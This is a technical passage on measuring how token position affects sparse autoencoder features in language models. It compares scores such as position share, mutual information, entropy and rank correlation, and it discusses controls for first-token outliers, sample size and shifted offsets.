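The threshold determines the size of the interaction. Only the threshold changes in the table, while the token and position terms stay the same. The second and third columns give the feature's strength on the 1 per cent of tokens.

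| Threshold | Strength, position term 0 | Strength, position term 1 | Position share | Token share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 79.8% | 20.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4% | 58.8% | 40.8% |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

With a threshold of 0, the ReLU changes nothing, so position adds 1 on every token and the feature is purely additive. With a threshold of 1, the feature stops firing on the other 99 per cent of tokens, so position matters only for the remaining tokens. Raising the threshold further shrinks both strengths but leaves the difference between them at 1, so position changes the strength by a larger proportion. At 3.5, the feature stops firing at half of the positions and becomes a joint feature like the one in the earlier example.

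For a feature that fires on a small class of tokens and nowhere else, there is a simple approximation. Let k be the standard deviation of its strength across positions, divided by its average strength, both measured on the tokens in the class. Then

total position effect ≈ k² / (1 + k²)

In the example, the strengths 0.5 and 1.5 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so k is 0.5 and the formula gives 20 per cent. If position changed the strength by only a tenth in either direction, the total effect would be about 1 per cent. The effect stays small unless position changes the feature's strength considerably.

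Decode Research now calls the L1 design that Bloom used a legacy architecture and recommends newer ones, including JumpReLU. A JumpReLU also sets values below a threshold to zero, but it doesn't subtract the threshold from the rest. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2.5 and no other constants, the feature in the example would fire at 3 or 4 instead of 0.5 or 1.5, and its total position effect would be only 2 per cent. But position would have a larger effect than under ReLU on tokens it pushes over the threshold. If the position term rose from 0 to 1, a token with a term of 2 would jump from 0 to 3, whereas under ReLU it would reach only 0.5.

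### Why the peak score misses mixed features

In the worked example, the mixed feature's average activation over all tokens is 0.005 at half the positions and 0.015 at the other half, so its peak score is 0.015. A positional feature that fires at strength 1.5 on every token in its range scores 1.5, a hundred times higher. The mixed feature would therefore rank far below the positional ones.

An ordinary word feature that fires on the same 1 per cent of tokens at a constant strength of 1.5 has the same peak score, 0.015. The score uses only the highest average, so it can't distinguish a feature that position affects strongly from one that it doesn't affect. Dividing the highest average by the lowest would separate the two, giving 3 for the position-dependent feature and 1 for the word feature. Subtracting the lowest from the highest would help little, because the difference is only 0.01 even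 for the position-dependent feature.

Rarer tokens make the problem worse. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) analysed 3.5 million features in five models and found that features for a single vocabulary item and its variants concentrate in layer 0. A feature that responds to four variants of one word fires on 0.008 per cent of the vocabulary. Even if its strength is 1.5 at some positions and zero at the others, its peak score is only about 0.0001. Averaging over the whole vocabulary is therefore least informative for single-token features, which are the most typical kind in this layer.

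Chughtai and Lau also examined token features by choosing a token, ranking the features by their average activation on it over all positions, and plotting the strongest ones. In most plots, some features had constant strength at every position, while weaker ones fired only over a limited range of positions. If position had tripled the strength of a leading feature, the plot would have shown it. This is reasonable evidence that strong mixing is uncommon among the main features for the tokens they plotted.

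The weaker features are harder to interpret. A positional feature fires over a limited range of positions whatever the token is, so it produces a bump in every token's plot. A joint feature for "river" at positions 10 to 20 would produce the same kind of bump, but only in the plot for "river", so distinguishing the two requires plots for other tokens.

A full test would need little more than Chughtai and Lau already had. For each feature, the 50,257 token terms, the 128 position terms and the threshold determine all 6.4 million activations. Researchers can first subtract the smallest position term from the largest. If this range is small compared with the strengths at which the feature fires, position hardly matters and they can set the feature aside. For the remaining features, the full set of activations gives the exact position, token and interaction shares. Chughtai and Lau did not report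 these figures, so the number of mixed features that the word "almost" allows for is unknown.

An SAE could explain 99 per cent of the variance with or without features that mix word and position, so accurate reconstruction doesn't settle the question either. If the SAE had learned a word and a range of positions as separate features, changes in the word feature's strength with position would usually add to the error, and training would discourage them. But a joint feature can point partly along the word direction and partly along the position direction, and then the same changes help to reconstruct the activation.

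### Equal weights and text frequencies

The peak score is an average that weights every vocabulary entry equally, so "the" counts for one part in 50,257, or 0.002 per cent, the same as an entry that almost never appears in text. In ordinary English text, a single common word can make up several per cent of all tokens. The 1 per cent of tokens in the worked example could therefore be about 500 vocabulary entries under equal weighting, or one frequent word in running text.

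For a feature that responds to a single word, the choice of token weights changes the position share but hardly affects the total position effect. Suppose a feature fires on "the" at half of the positions, and "the" makes up 4 per cent of the text. Its position share is 2 per cent if tokens are weighted by their frequency in the text and 0.001 per cent if they are weighted equally. Its total position effect is 51 per cent with frequency weights and 50 per cent with equal weights.

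The weights matter much more when a feature responds to several tokens in different ways. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on "the" at every position, and on nine rare tokens at only half of the positions. With equal weights, the nine rare tokens together count nine times as much as "the", and the total position effect is 41 per cent. If tokens are weighted by frequency instead, and "the" makes up 4 per cent of the text and the nine rare tokens together make up 0.01 per cent, the total position effect falls below 0.1 per cent.

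Both figures are correct. Weighting tokens by their frequency in text measures how much position matters when the SAE processes ordinary text, so it is the better choice for judging a label that researchers will use on such text. Weighting all tokens equally can reveal unusual behaviour on rare tokens that frequency weighting would hide. But it also gives a lot of weight to tokens that rarely or never appeared in the SAE's training data, and the SAE's responses to those may be close to arbitrary.

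A researcher can weight tokens by their frequency in text and still enumerate every pair of token and position. If each pair's weight is the token's frequency multiplied by 1/128, token and position remain independent, so the shares still add up to 1. The result only approximates real text, since some of the pairs never occur. For example, if every text begins with the same special marker, no other token appears at the first position.

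### What happens past the 128th token

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors, but the training data for Bloom's SAEs included only the first 128. In the comments on Bloom's post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, reported that two of the SAEs damaged the model's predictions far more than Bloom had found. Logan Riggs traced the disagreement to text length, since Bloom had used passages of 128 tokens and Marks had used longer ones. When Marks limited the passages to 128 tokens, the results agreed with Bloom's.

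Chughtai and Lau used the layer 0 SAE to find out why. Past the 128th token, positional features for much earlier positions start to fire again, so the SAE's output represents a late token as an early one. This is plausible because the features' responses are nearly sinusoidal. Training ensured that each response rose above zero only once in the first 128 positions, but did not prevent it from rising again later.

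Token features also become unreliable. Their strengths are stable up to the 128th token and then become noisy, and some features fire on tokens that should not activate them. For example, one feature that responds to arrows such as "->" also fires on "leep" late in the text.

The threshold explains how this can happen. As an invented example, suppose the arrow feature has a threshold of 2.5, a token term of 3 for arrows and 2 for "leep", and a position term of 0 throughout the first 128 positions. It fires at 0.5 on arrows and does not fire on "leep". If a later, unfamiliar position vector contributes 1, the feature fires at 1.5 on arrows and 0.5 on "leep". At layer 0, a late position can make a feature fire on a new token only by raising the position term. The arrow feature's total position effect could therefore be zero over the first 128 positions and substantial over all 1,024.

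Chughtai and Lau distinguish two sources of error. The SAE has no features for the new position vectors, so it can't rebuild them. It also never learned to keep those vectors from activating its existing features. The second source seems to matter a great deal, because they find that the SAE's reconstruction can be significantly worse than a random vector of similar length. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the correct one, so its squared error is about twice that of an output of zero. Leaving out the position vector would produce a much smaller error, so most of an error that large must come from features that fire when they shouldn't.

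They suggest that a little more training on longer texts might fix the problem. They also caution that it may not matter much for current models, which no longer use learned position embeddings. They say that SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of models with rotary encoding, do not seem to have the problem.

The comparison in the comments on Bloom's post only partly supports this caveat. Marks had trained an SAE on a small Pythia model, and it continued to work on longer texts. But his training sequences varied in length, with padding before the shorter ones, whereas Bloom's SAEs were trained only on passages of 128 tokens. The difference in either the model or the training sequences could explain the result. Another commenter blamed the problem on the combination of learned position embeddings and short training texts, and thought changing either one would fix it.

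The enumeration would be of little use for rotary models. They don't add a position vector to the token embedding, so a token has the same activation at every position before the first attention layer. Every feature of an SAE trained there would therefore have a total position effect of zero.

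## Other scores: mutual information, entropy and rank correlation

Most researchers who searched for positional neurons or features used scores other than the position share. Some of these scores detect rare features that the position share nearly misses, but others miss features that depend entirely on position.

### Mutual information between firing and position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for positional neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models that, like GPT-2, add a vector for absolute position to each token. They studied single neurons in the feed-forward networks, not SAE features. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each one is either exactly 0 or positive, and the researchers recorded only whether it fired. They ran the models on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of code. Then they computed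 the mutual information between firing and position:

I = (1/T) Σₜ [ rₜ log(rₜ / r) + (1 − rₜ) log((1 − rₜ) / (1 − r)) ]

Here T is the number of positions, rₜ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron fires at position t, and r is the fraction of all tokens on which it fires. The result is 0 if the neuron fires equally often at every position. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A neuron that fires on every token in the first half of the text and on none in the second half scores 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no variable. Like the position share, mutual information detects any pattern over positions, including bumps and waves, but it ignores how strongly the neuron fires.

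Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05. That threshold is too low to guarantee that a neuron depends on position rather than content, which is how they describe the neurons that pass. A neuron that fires on 34 per cent of tokens in the first half of each text and 66 per cent in the second passes with a score of 0.075 bits, or 0.052 with natural logarithms, yet its position share is only 10 per cent. Their plots of firing frequency against position are better evidence. In all three kinds of text, some neurons fired on every token in one range of positions and on none in another, so the words in those ranges can't have mattered.

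The threshold also excludes some neurons that depend on nothing but position. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of firing,

H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

which is small when the neuron rarely fires. The search began because the researchers had noticed neurons that never fired after the first few positions. Yet a neuron that fires on every token at the first ten of 2,048 positions, and nowhere else, scores 0.045 bits and fails the test. Most SAE features fire rarely, so a fixed threshold would suit them badly. Dividing I by H(r) solves this problem, since the result is the fraction of the uncertainty about firing that position removes, and it always runs from 0 to 1.

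### Positional neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Voita and colleagues compared OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In most models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons were "oscillatory", meaning they fired in alternating ranges of positions. The second layer of the smallest model had ten strong oscillatory neurons whose ranges were shifted copies of each other. Together these neurons covered every position, and none was redundant.

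The larger models had no oscillatory neurons and relied on cruder patterns, such as neurons firing only before or only after a certain position. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that were always on in one range and always off in another were replaced by neurons that reached only one of these extremes. The researchers conclude that larger models represent absolute position less precisely, even though every OPT model receives it at the input.

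The number of positional neurons rose and fell twice across the layers, once in the first third of the model and again in the rest, where the patterns were weaker. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers use position to detect short patterns and the later ones use it to handle longer contexts, but they did not test this.

They also trained two small models, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed strong positional neurons, which fits the earlier finding that a causal transformer can learn position without position vectors. Only the model with position vectors developed oscillatory neurons. It had none after 150,000 training batches but had some after 300,000.

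In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They found position neurons concentrated in layers 0 to 2. This finding covers only the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons that had a close match in the other models, so later layers could contain positional neurons that differ from one model to the next.

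Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons somewhat unexpected, because the model could have learned the same outputs directly in its position vectors. Their result also depends on what counts as firing. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that almost never outputs exactly 0, so researchers have to choose a definition, which they did not have to do for OPT. SAE features can be exactly 0, so the formula is easy to apply to them. But neuron counts are a poor guide to feature counts, because an SAE can spread one feature over many neurons.

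For other families of neuron, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit. They scored a label by how much it reduced the variance of the neuron's activation:

variance reduction = 1 − [ (1 − β) Var(v | y = 0) + β Var(v | y = 1) ] / Var(v)

where v is the activation, y is the label and β is the fraction of tokens with y = 1. This is the same ratio as the position share, with two groups of tokens instead of one group per position. If y marks positions 10 to 20, the formula measures how much of the variance that window explains.

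The label can also be a combination, such as "the word is *river* and the position is between 10 and 20". The imaginary joint feature scores 100 per cent on that label, far more than on either half alone. Testing a combined label is a good way to confirm a particular suspicion, but the researcher has to think of the right combination first.

### The entropy of positions and of tokens

Another approach considers only the tokens on which a feature fires. If qₜ is the fraction of the feature's firings that occur at position t, then

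position entropy = −Σₜ qₜ log₂ qₜ

A feature that fires equally often at all T positions has an entropy of log₂ T, and one that fires at a single position has an entropy of 0. Token entropy is the same sum over vocabulary entries instead of positions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses it to describe the variety of tokens an SAE feature fires on.

Unlike the position share, position entropy works well for rare features, because its sum excludes tokens that don't activate the feature. The joint feature fires at only 11 positions, so its position entropy is log₂ 11, no matter how rare the word "river" is.

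Neuroscientists use an equivalent score for cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* applies it to mice running along a track divided into 24 sections:

information per spike = Σᵢ Pᵢ (rᵢ / r) log₂(rᵢ / r)

where Pᵢ is the fraction of time the mouse spends in section i, rᵢ is the cell's firing rate there, and r is its average rate. If we replace the sections of the track with T equally common token positions, the result is exactly log₂ T minus the position entropy. For a rare feature, multiplying it by the feature's firing rate gives almost the same figure as the mutual information, so these three scores differ mainly in how they treat rarity.

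SAE features that rarely fire have the same problem as cells that rarely fire. A feature that has fired five times can't have a measured position entropy above log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, even if its firing doesn't depend on position. In texts of 110 tokens, the true entropy of such a feature would be 6.8 bits. A rare feature will therefore look positional unless the researcher compares it with the same number of firings at random positions.

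*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a July 2026 paper, uses entropies to sort individual features of a dictionary for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. It computes one entropy for the positions at which a feature fires, one for the tokens on which it fires, and one for the tokens just before those. It then uses these entropies and a measure of how the activation entries behind the feature vary together to classify the feature as positional, neuron-pattern, other or incoherent. A positional feature has a low position entropy and a high token entropy, but the paper does not give the threshold between low and high.

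The paper's one positional example is feature 2909, which fires on tokens such as "In", "#" and "package". The paper describes it as firing at the beginning of sentences, but it probably fires on the first token of the input, which would make it a feature for absolute rather than structural position. In each sample text, the highlighted token is the first word of the sample, such as "Every" in a text that opens with "Every industry". A feature for sentence beginnings would also have a high position entropy, because sentences begin at many different points in the 128-token inputs.

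Token entropy contributed little to this classification, so position entropy must have set feature 2909 apart. The feature's token entropy is 6.32 bits, which is between those of two features that the paper classes as incoherent (5.98 and 6.62 bits). It is also below the medians of 7.90 and 7.97 bits that the paper reports for two groups of features in a dictionary of the same design.

Both entropies count every firing once, regardless of strength. In the earlier example, a feature fired on 1 per cent of tokens at every position, but three times as strongly at half the positions as at the other half. Its position entropy is the maximum and its mutual information with position is 0, although its total position effect is 20 per cent.

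### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces each activation and each position with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation:

ρ = Cov(rank f, rank P) / ( SD(rank f) × SD(rank P) )

Rank correlation is 1 if the activation always rises with position, whether in a straight line or a curve, and −1 if it always falls. Tied values share their average rank. The score suits features whose activation tracks the distance from a boundary. Sun and colleagues computed it on Gemma 2 2B for distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input, and treated a score above 0.4 or below −0.4 as a sign of position tracking.

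They projected the residual stream onto each feature's direction instead of using the feature's activations, so tokens below the feature's threshold counted too. This avoids many tied zeros, but the score then describes a direction in the model's activations rather than when the feature fires. A label explains when the feature fires, so a high correlation below the threshold may be irrelevant to the label.

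Rank correlation fails when the activation rises and then falls with position. A feature that fires on every token at positions 10 to 20 of a 110-token text has a correlation with position of −0.43, just strong enough to pass a cutoff of 0.4. If we move the window to positions 50 to 60, the correlation is −0.005, though position still determines exactly when the feature fires. Most of the positional features in the first layer of GPT-2 small fire on a single stretch of the text, and rank correlation would miss those near the middle.

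The rank correlation for a wave depends on where the wave starts and how often it repeats. A sine wave that completes one cycle over the text has a rank correlation of −0.75, and one that completes ten cycles has −0.075. If the wave begins and ends at a peak, the correlation is 0.

Rank correlation also depends on which tokens are included. Suppose the feature that triples its strength at half of the positions does so in the second half of the text. Its rank correlation with position is 0.87 over only the tokens on which it fires, but 0.0004 over all tokens, because 99 per cent of the activations are tied at zero.

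*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* studies a model that reads molecules written as strings of symbols. For each feature, the researchers computed a correlation in every molecule where the feature fired on at least three tokens, averaged the correlations over molecules, and required an average of 0.6 in either direction. The low minimum let them include features for rare symbols, such as those for chemical bonds. But if only three tokens enter the calculation, a random order gives a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in three, so averaging over many molecules is essential.

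### The imaginary features under every score

The word feature fires on "river" anywhere, the window feature on any word at positions 10 to 20, and the joint feature only on "river" at positions 10 to 20. To compute their scores, suppose every text has 110 tokens, numbered from 1, so the window covers 10 per cent of positions. The vocabulary has 100 equally common words, which occur independently of position, and all features fire at strength 1.

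A fourth invented feature, the switch feature, makes the comparison harder. It fires on "river" in the first half of the text and on "table" in the second half. It is entangled because changing "table" to "river" raises its activation by 1 at position 15 and lowers it by 1 at position 100.

| Score | Word | Window | Joint | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position share | 0% | 100% | 0.9% | 0% |
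| Peak score | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mutual information, firing and position (bits) | 0 | 0.469 | 0.0033 | 0 |
| The same, divided by the entropy of firing | 0% | 100% | 29% | 0% |
| Position entropy (bits) | 6.78 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.78 |
| Rank correlation with position | 0 | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Token entropy (bits) | 0 | 6.64 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance reduction, label "*river* at positions 10 to 20" | 9.9% | 0.9% | 100% | 9.9% |
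| Total position effect | 0% | 100% | 90.1% | 50.5% |
| Mutual information, firing and position, for a known token (bits) | 0 | 0.469 | 0.0047 | 0.020 |

The first six scores use only positions and activations, and all six are identical for the switch feature and the word feature. At every position, each feature fires on exactly 1 per cent of tokens, always at strength 1, so any score computed only from positions and activations must give both features the same value. Such scores therefore can't, in general, reveal entanglement.

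Position entropy can still raise a suspicion of entanglement. The joint feature's position entropy is clearly low, and its mutual information is 29 per cent of the uncertainty about firing, compared with a position share of 0.9 per cent. But the window feature has the same position entropy and isn't entangled.

Adding token entropy separates these two. If tokens and positions are independent, a feature that fires on few tokens and at few positions must depend on both. The two entropies can mislead when that independence fails. For example, a feature for a marker that opens every text scores 0 on both, although it may respond only to the token or only to the position. The two entropies also can't distinguish the switch feature from an ordinary feature that fires on both "river" and "table" at every position.

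### Holding the content fixed

A second measurement, which changes only the position and keeps the content the same, shows that the switch feature depends on position. If we move "river" from position 15 to position 100, the word feature keeps firing but the switch feature stops. The total position effect averages such changes over the whole text. It is 0 for the word feature and 50.5 per cent for the switch feature.

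Mutual information has a corresponding version. For each token in the vocabulary, we compute I from that token's occurrences alone, and then average the results, weighted by how common each token is:

I(firing; position | token) = Σ_tok p(tok) × I_tok

Position completely determines whether the switch feature fires on "river", and the two halves of the text are equally long, so I_tok is 1 bit for "river". For the same reason, it is 1 bit for "table". It is 0 for the other 98 words. Since "river" and "table" make up 2 per cent of tokens, the average is 0.02 bits.

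*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) sets out a finer division of the information that two variables X and Y together give about a third variable A. One part is unique to X, another is unique to Y, a redundant part is available from either, and the remainder is called synergy:

synergy = I(A; X, Y) − unique(X) − unique(Y) − redundant

For the switch feature, position (X) alone gives no information about firing (A), so position's unique part and the redundant part are both 0. All 0.02 bits that position contributes are therefore synergy. For the window feature, the token alone gives no information and position alone determines whether the feature fires, so all 0.469 bits are unique to position.

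Researchers still have to interpret the total position effect alongside the position share and, in later layers, move a whole passage instead of a single token.

### Choosing a score

The position share is the best score for finding purely positional features in a large dictionary, because a high value leaves little of a feature's activation for anything else to explain. Mutual information divided by the entropy of firing serves the same purpose for analyses that ignore how strongly a feature fires.

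Position entropy is more useful for deciding whether a label needs to mention a range of positions. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of positions, which is 11 for both the window feature and the joint feature. Rank correlation is the natural score for a feature that seems to track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, but a low value is not evidence that position is irrelevant.

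To find out whether position changes a feature's response to content, a researcher needs the total position effect. Measuring it for every feature in a later layer takes much more computation than the other scores, so the researcher may want to make a shortlist first. It is better to shortlist features with low position entropy than those with a high position share, which would leave out nearly all rare joint features. The entropy shortlist will still miss features like the switch feature and those that change only in strength, so the researcher should also move passages for a random sample of the features left off it.

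## Choosing the text, the positions and the controls

The sample of text used to compute these scores can change a result more than the choice of score. For example, leaving out one token from each text can reduce a feature's position share from 94 per cent to zero.

### The first position and other outliers

That token is usually the first. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the norm of the residual stream is more than ten times as large at the first position as at the others, except in the earliest layers and the last one. They also inspected by hand the features that fired most often in various SAEs for layer 8, and the third most frequent was always a first-position feature. It fired on about 30 per cent of tokens, mostly weakly and with no visible pattern, but its activation at the first token was typically between 14.6 and 14.8.

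Suppose such a feature has strength 14.7 at the first of 64 positions and strength 1 on a random 30 per cent of later tokens. Its average strength is 14.7 at the first position and 0.3 at each of the others, so position explains 94 per cent of its variance. Excluding the first position reduces that share to 0.

The first position also dominates the variance of the activations as a whole. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, examined the leading principal direction of GPT-2 small's activations before layer 10, the direction along which they vary most. It almost exactly matched the direction of the outliers at the first position, and the end-of-text markers between documents had smaller outliers along it. Replacing its values at later positions with values from other texts changed the model's output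 little, and less than doing the same for any of the other 29 leading directions.

An SAE can therefore score very well by reconstructing one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33.0 per cent of the "content variance" unexplained. The term covers all variance outside the leading direction, including any that comes from position. This variance makes up little more than 0.1 per cent of the total, so the unexplained third is about 0.04 per cent of the total.

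The outliers also affect counts of positional features. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 features that helped rebuild the leading direction and fired almost exclusively at the start marker. Classifying features by position share would label all 62 as positional, although only 3 per cent reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE from different starting weights.

Dropping the first position solves the problem in some models but not in others. The table gives Delisle and Tan's measurements of the leading direction's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens.

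| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why outliers occur at the first position and elsewhere. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 per cent of vocabulary items produced extreme activations in the middle layers when they came first, but rarely did so in other positions. Because the first token attends only to itself, attention consistently pushes it towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies. Attention can push full stops and line breaks towards the same direction, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

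A cutoff on the length of the activation vector catches outliers at any token position, but it needs checking at each layer. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8 per cent of tokens, or about one per 128-token text, and the leading direction's share fell from over 99 per cent to under 3 per cent. At layer 30, however, the highest cutoff removed nothing.

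The first entry in a row of a data file may not be the first token of the text. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first entry of each row lowered the leading direction's share only from 77 to 67 per cent, while also dropping the special tokens lowered it to 15 per cent. This is probably because padding was added before the shorter texts, which moved the start marker further along the row.

The outliers are still part of the model's computation. Gao and colleagues found that the first position was the easiest to reconstruct relative to its size, but in the layers with outliers, replacing the activations with the SAE's output harmed predictions most at that position. Researchers should therefore report each result both with and without the outlier tokens. They should also state the length of the texts, because one outlier per text affects the result less when the texts are longer. In a released SAE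 for Pythia-160M, the leading direction accounted for 88 per cent of the variance with 128-token texts and 33 per cent with 2,049-token texts.

Position can also affect a feature through the way the SAE selects active features. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and suggest that the residual stream contains more features there. TopK keeps only the k strongest features at each token, so it could drop a feature late in the text even if that feature's own input has not changed. Recording the feature's strength before the TopK step shows whether this has happened.

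### Content that comes early

Titles, author names and dates tend to appear at the start of a document, so a feature that responds only to them will have a position share above zero, even if it responds to a given name in the same way at every position. Suppose a feature for personal names fires on 20 per cent of tokens at the first ten positions, because many texts open with a byline, and on 1 per cent of tokens after that. In texts of 128 tokens, its position share is 10.7 per cent.

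Comparing whole documents with windows cut from random places helps separate features that respond to position from features that respond to text usually found there. In random windows, a byline is as likely to fall at position 90 as at position 5, so the name feature's share drops to about zero, while a feature that responds to the token's index keeps its share. Some bias remains if the documents are only slightly longer than the windows, because a document's first word can only be the first word of a window. Joining the documents end to end before cutting avoids this.

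Joined text also provides a direct test of whether a feature follows the start of the document or the start of the input, because it contains document openings at every index. If the feature fires as strongly on openings in the middle of a sample as on those at the beginning, it is following the start of the document. Braun and colleagues used joined text in samples of 1,024 tokens, with a marker between documents. The markers belong on the list of tokens to leave out because they can be outliers, as they were in GPT-2.

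Texts of unequal length introduce another bias. Delisle and Tan used separate paragraphs from Wikipedia, cut off at 128 tokens. In one of their tests, 128 paragraphs came to 9,811 GPT-2 tokens, an average of 77 per paragraph. Headings and short paragraphs in such a sample contribute only to the early positions, so the late positions come entirely from long paragraphs. Using only texts that fill the whole window removes this difference.

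### How much text a feature needs

A small sample produces a position share even when position has no effect. If n texts contribute to the average at each position, these averages scatter around the overall average with a variance of about Var(f)/n, so the measured share is about 1/n. For T positions and N tokens in total, with the activations in random order, the expected value is exactly

expected share = (T − 1) / (N − 1)

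For 1,024 positions, the expected value e is 1.0 per cent with 100 texts and 0.01 per cent with 10,000. A researcher can correct for it by subtracting e from the measured share and dividing the result by 1 − e. Features that position doesn't affect will then average zero, so about half of them will come out slightly negative.

Grouping positions into bins reduces the noise. With 32 bins of 32 positions, the position share expected from noise alone is only 0.03 per cent for 100 texts. But wide bins underestimate the share for features that fire in a narrow window. A feature that fires on every token at positions 10 to 20, and nowhere else, has a true position share of 100 per cent, but these bins would give 34 per cent. Bins that double in width (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on) would give 55 per cent. Doubling bins suit GPT-2, whose positional features are narrowest at the start of the text,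 but they would greatly underestimate the share for a feature with a narrow window at position 800.

The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, and they are not. A feature for legal prose may fire on twenty tokens in a row, so a bin of 32 positions contains far fewer independent observations than tokens. A shuffled baseline allows for this:

1. Leave out the outlier tokens, so that their extreme values don't move to ordinary positions.
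2. Rotate each text's list of activations by a random number of places, moving the entries that run off the end to the beginning. This preserves runs of firing but breaks the link with position.
3. Recompute the score, and repeat many times.
4. Compare the real score with the distribution of shuffled ones.

A dictionary of 24,576 features needs a strict threshold, since about 246 of them would pass a 1 per cent threshold by chance. If a feature passes the strict threshold, its average activation varies with position in that sample, but the baseline can't show whether this is because of the token's index or content that comes early.

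Rare features need much more text. The earlier "river" feature, which fires on one token in 10,000 and only at positions 10 to 20, has a true position share of about 0.01 per cent. With 10,000 texts, chance alone produces a share of the same size. However, all of the roughly eleven firings in that sample would be in the window, where only about 0.1 would fall by chance. Comparing position entropy with a shuffled baseline would easily detect this concentration. With 100 texts, the feature would probably not fire at all. The number of firings is therefore a better measure of sample size than the number of tokens, and it should be reported with every score.

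### Running the same passage at several offsets

Random windows make content independent of position on average, but each token still appears at only one position. A stronger control is to run the same passage at several offsets from the start of the input. This gives a table with one row for each token c of each passage and one column for each offset k. Every cell contains one activation, so position and content are independent. Dividing the average variance within a row by Var(f) gives the total position effect, and dividing the variance of the column averages by Var(f) gives the position share. There is no residual, because the model always gives the same output for the same input. The offsets should be closer together than the narrowest window of interest and should keep the whole passage within the SAE's training length, since its features can become unreliable beyond that.

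For rare features, the researcher should choose passages by their content, such as a particular word. Choosing passages where the feature has already fired would miss tokens that it responds to only at other positions. It would also make the feature seem to weaken whenever a passage is moved, because every passage would start at a position where the feature is known to fire. Passages chosen for a particular word don't have the variance of ordinary text, so the researcher should report the feature's average strength at each offset instead of a share of variance.

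### Shifting the indices in GPT-2

In GPT-2, a researcher can change the position vectors without changing the text. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "phase shift" and gives a sentence's tokens the indices 101, 102, 103 and so on instead of 1, 2, 3. The paper compares the model's predictions, but the same procedure works for SAE features. For a quick first check, *SHAPE* (2021) offers a simpler measure, the average cosine similarity between a translation model's activations for the same input at offsets of 0, 100, 250 and 500.

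A shifted sentence is unusual input because almost no training text begins at index 101. More than 70 per cent of the test sentences had their best GPT-2 score with no shift. Sinha and colleagues found that their models did better when they kept a start token at the first index and shifted only the sentence. This also makes sense for GPT-2, because its attention relies on an outlier at the first position, and shifting every index would leave no token with the first position vector.

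Keeping the start token in place leaves a gap in the position indices, which is also unusual input for the model and may cause some of the measured effect. Repeating the test on a few passages with real text before them, and normal indices throughout, gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect comes from the unusual input.

### Putting text in front in rotary models

In a rotary model, shifting every position index by the same amount should change nothing, because the distances between tokens stay the same. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on 33 public models in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*. In 32-bit arithmetic, shifting the indices changed 40 of 948,000 answers from models with rotary encoding or ALiBi, another relative position scheme. Models with absolute position embeddings lost 13 to 52 percentage points of accuracy at a shift of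 256.

Rotary models infer absolute position from the number of earlier tokens and from the first token. A uniform shift changes neither, so a model's features may still depend on absolute position when this test gives zero. The test is useful mainly for finding bugs, and even then the number format matters. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) reports that in BFloat16, a common 16-bit format, a uniform shift changes attention slightly, mostly through the first token.

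To change position in a way that a rotary model can detect, the researcher has to put text in front of the passage. This also changes the context, and the common ways of making the added text neutral have problems:

- **Masking:** *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid the filler from attention while the indices kept counting, and found that accuracy still fell. But Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that masking 32,000 tokens of filler cost Qwen2.5-1.5B 46 points of accuracy in a retrieval task, while the same filler left visible cost nothing. Masking creates a long gap in the indices, and Zhang and colleagues found that a gap changes answers under every encoding. It also leaves the number of visible tokens unchanged, and that number is one of the things the test needs to vary.
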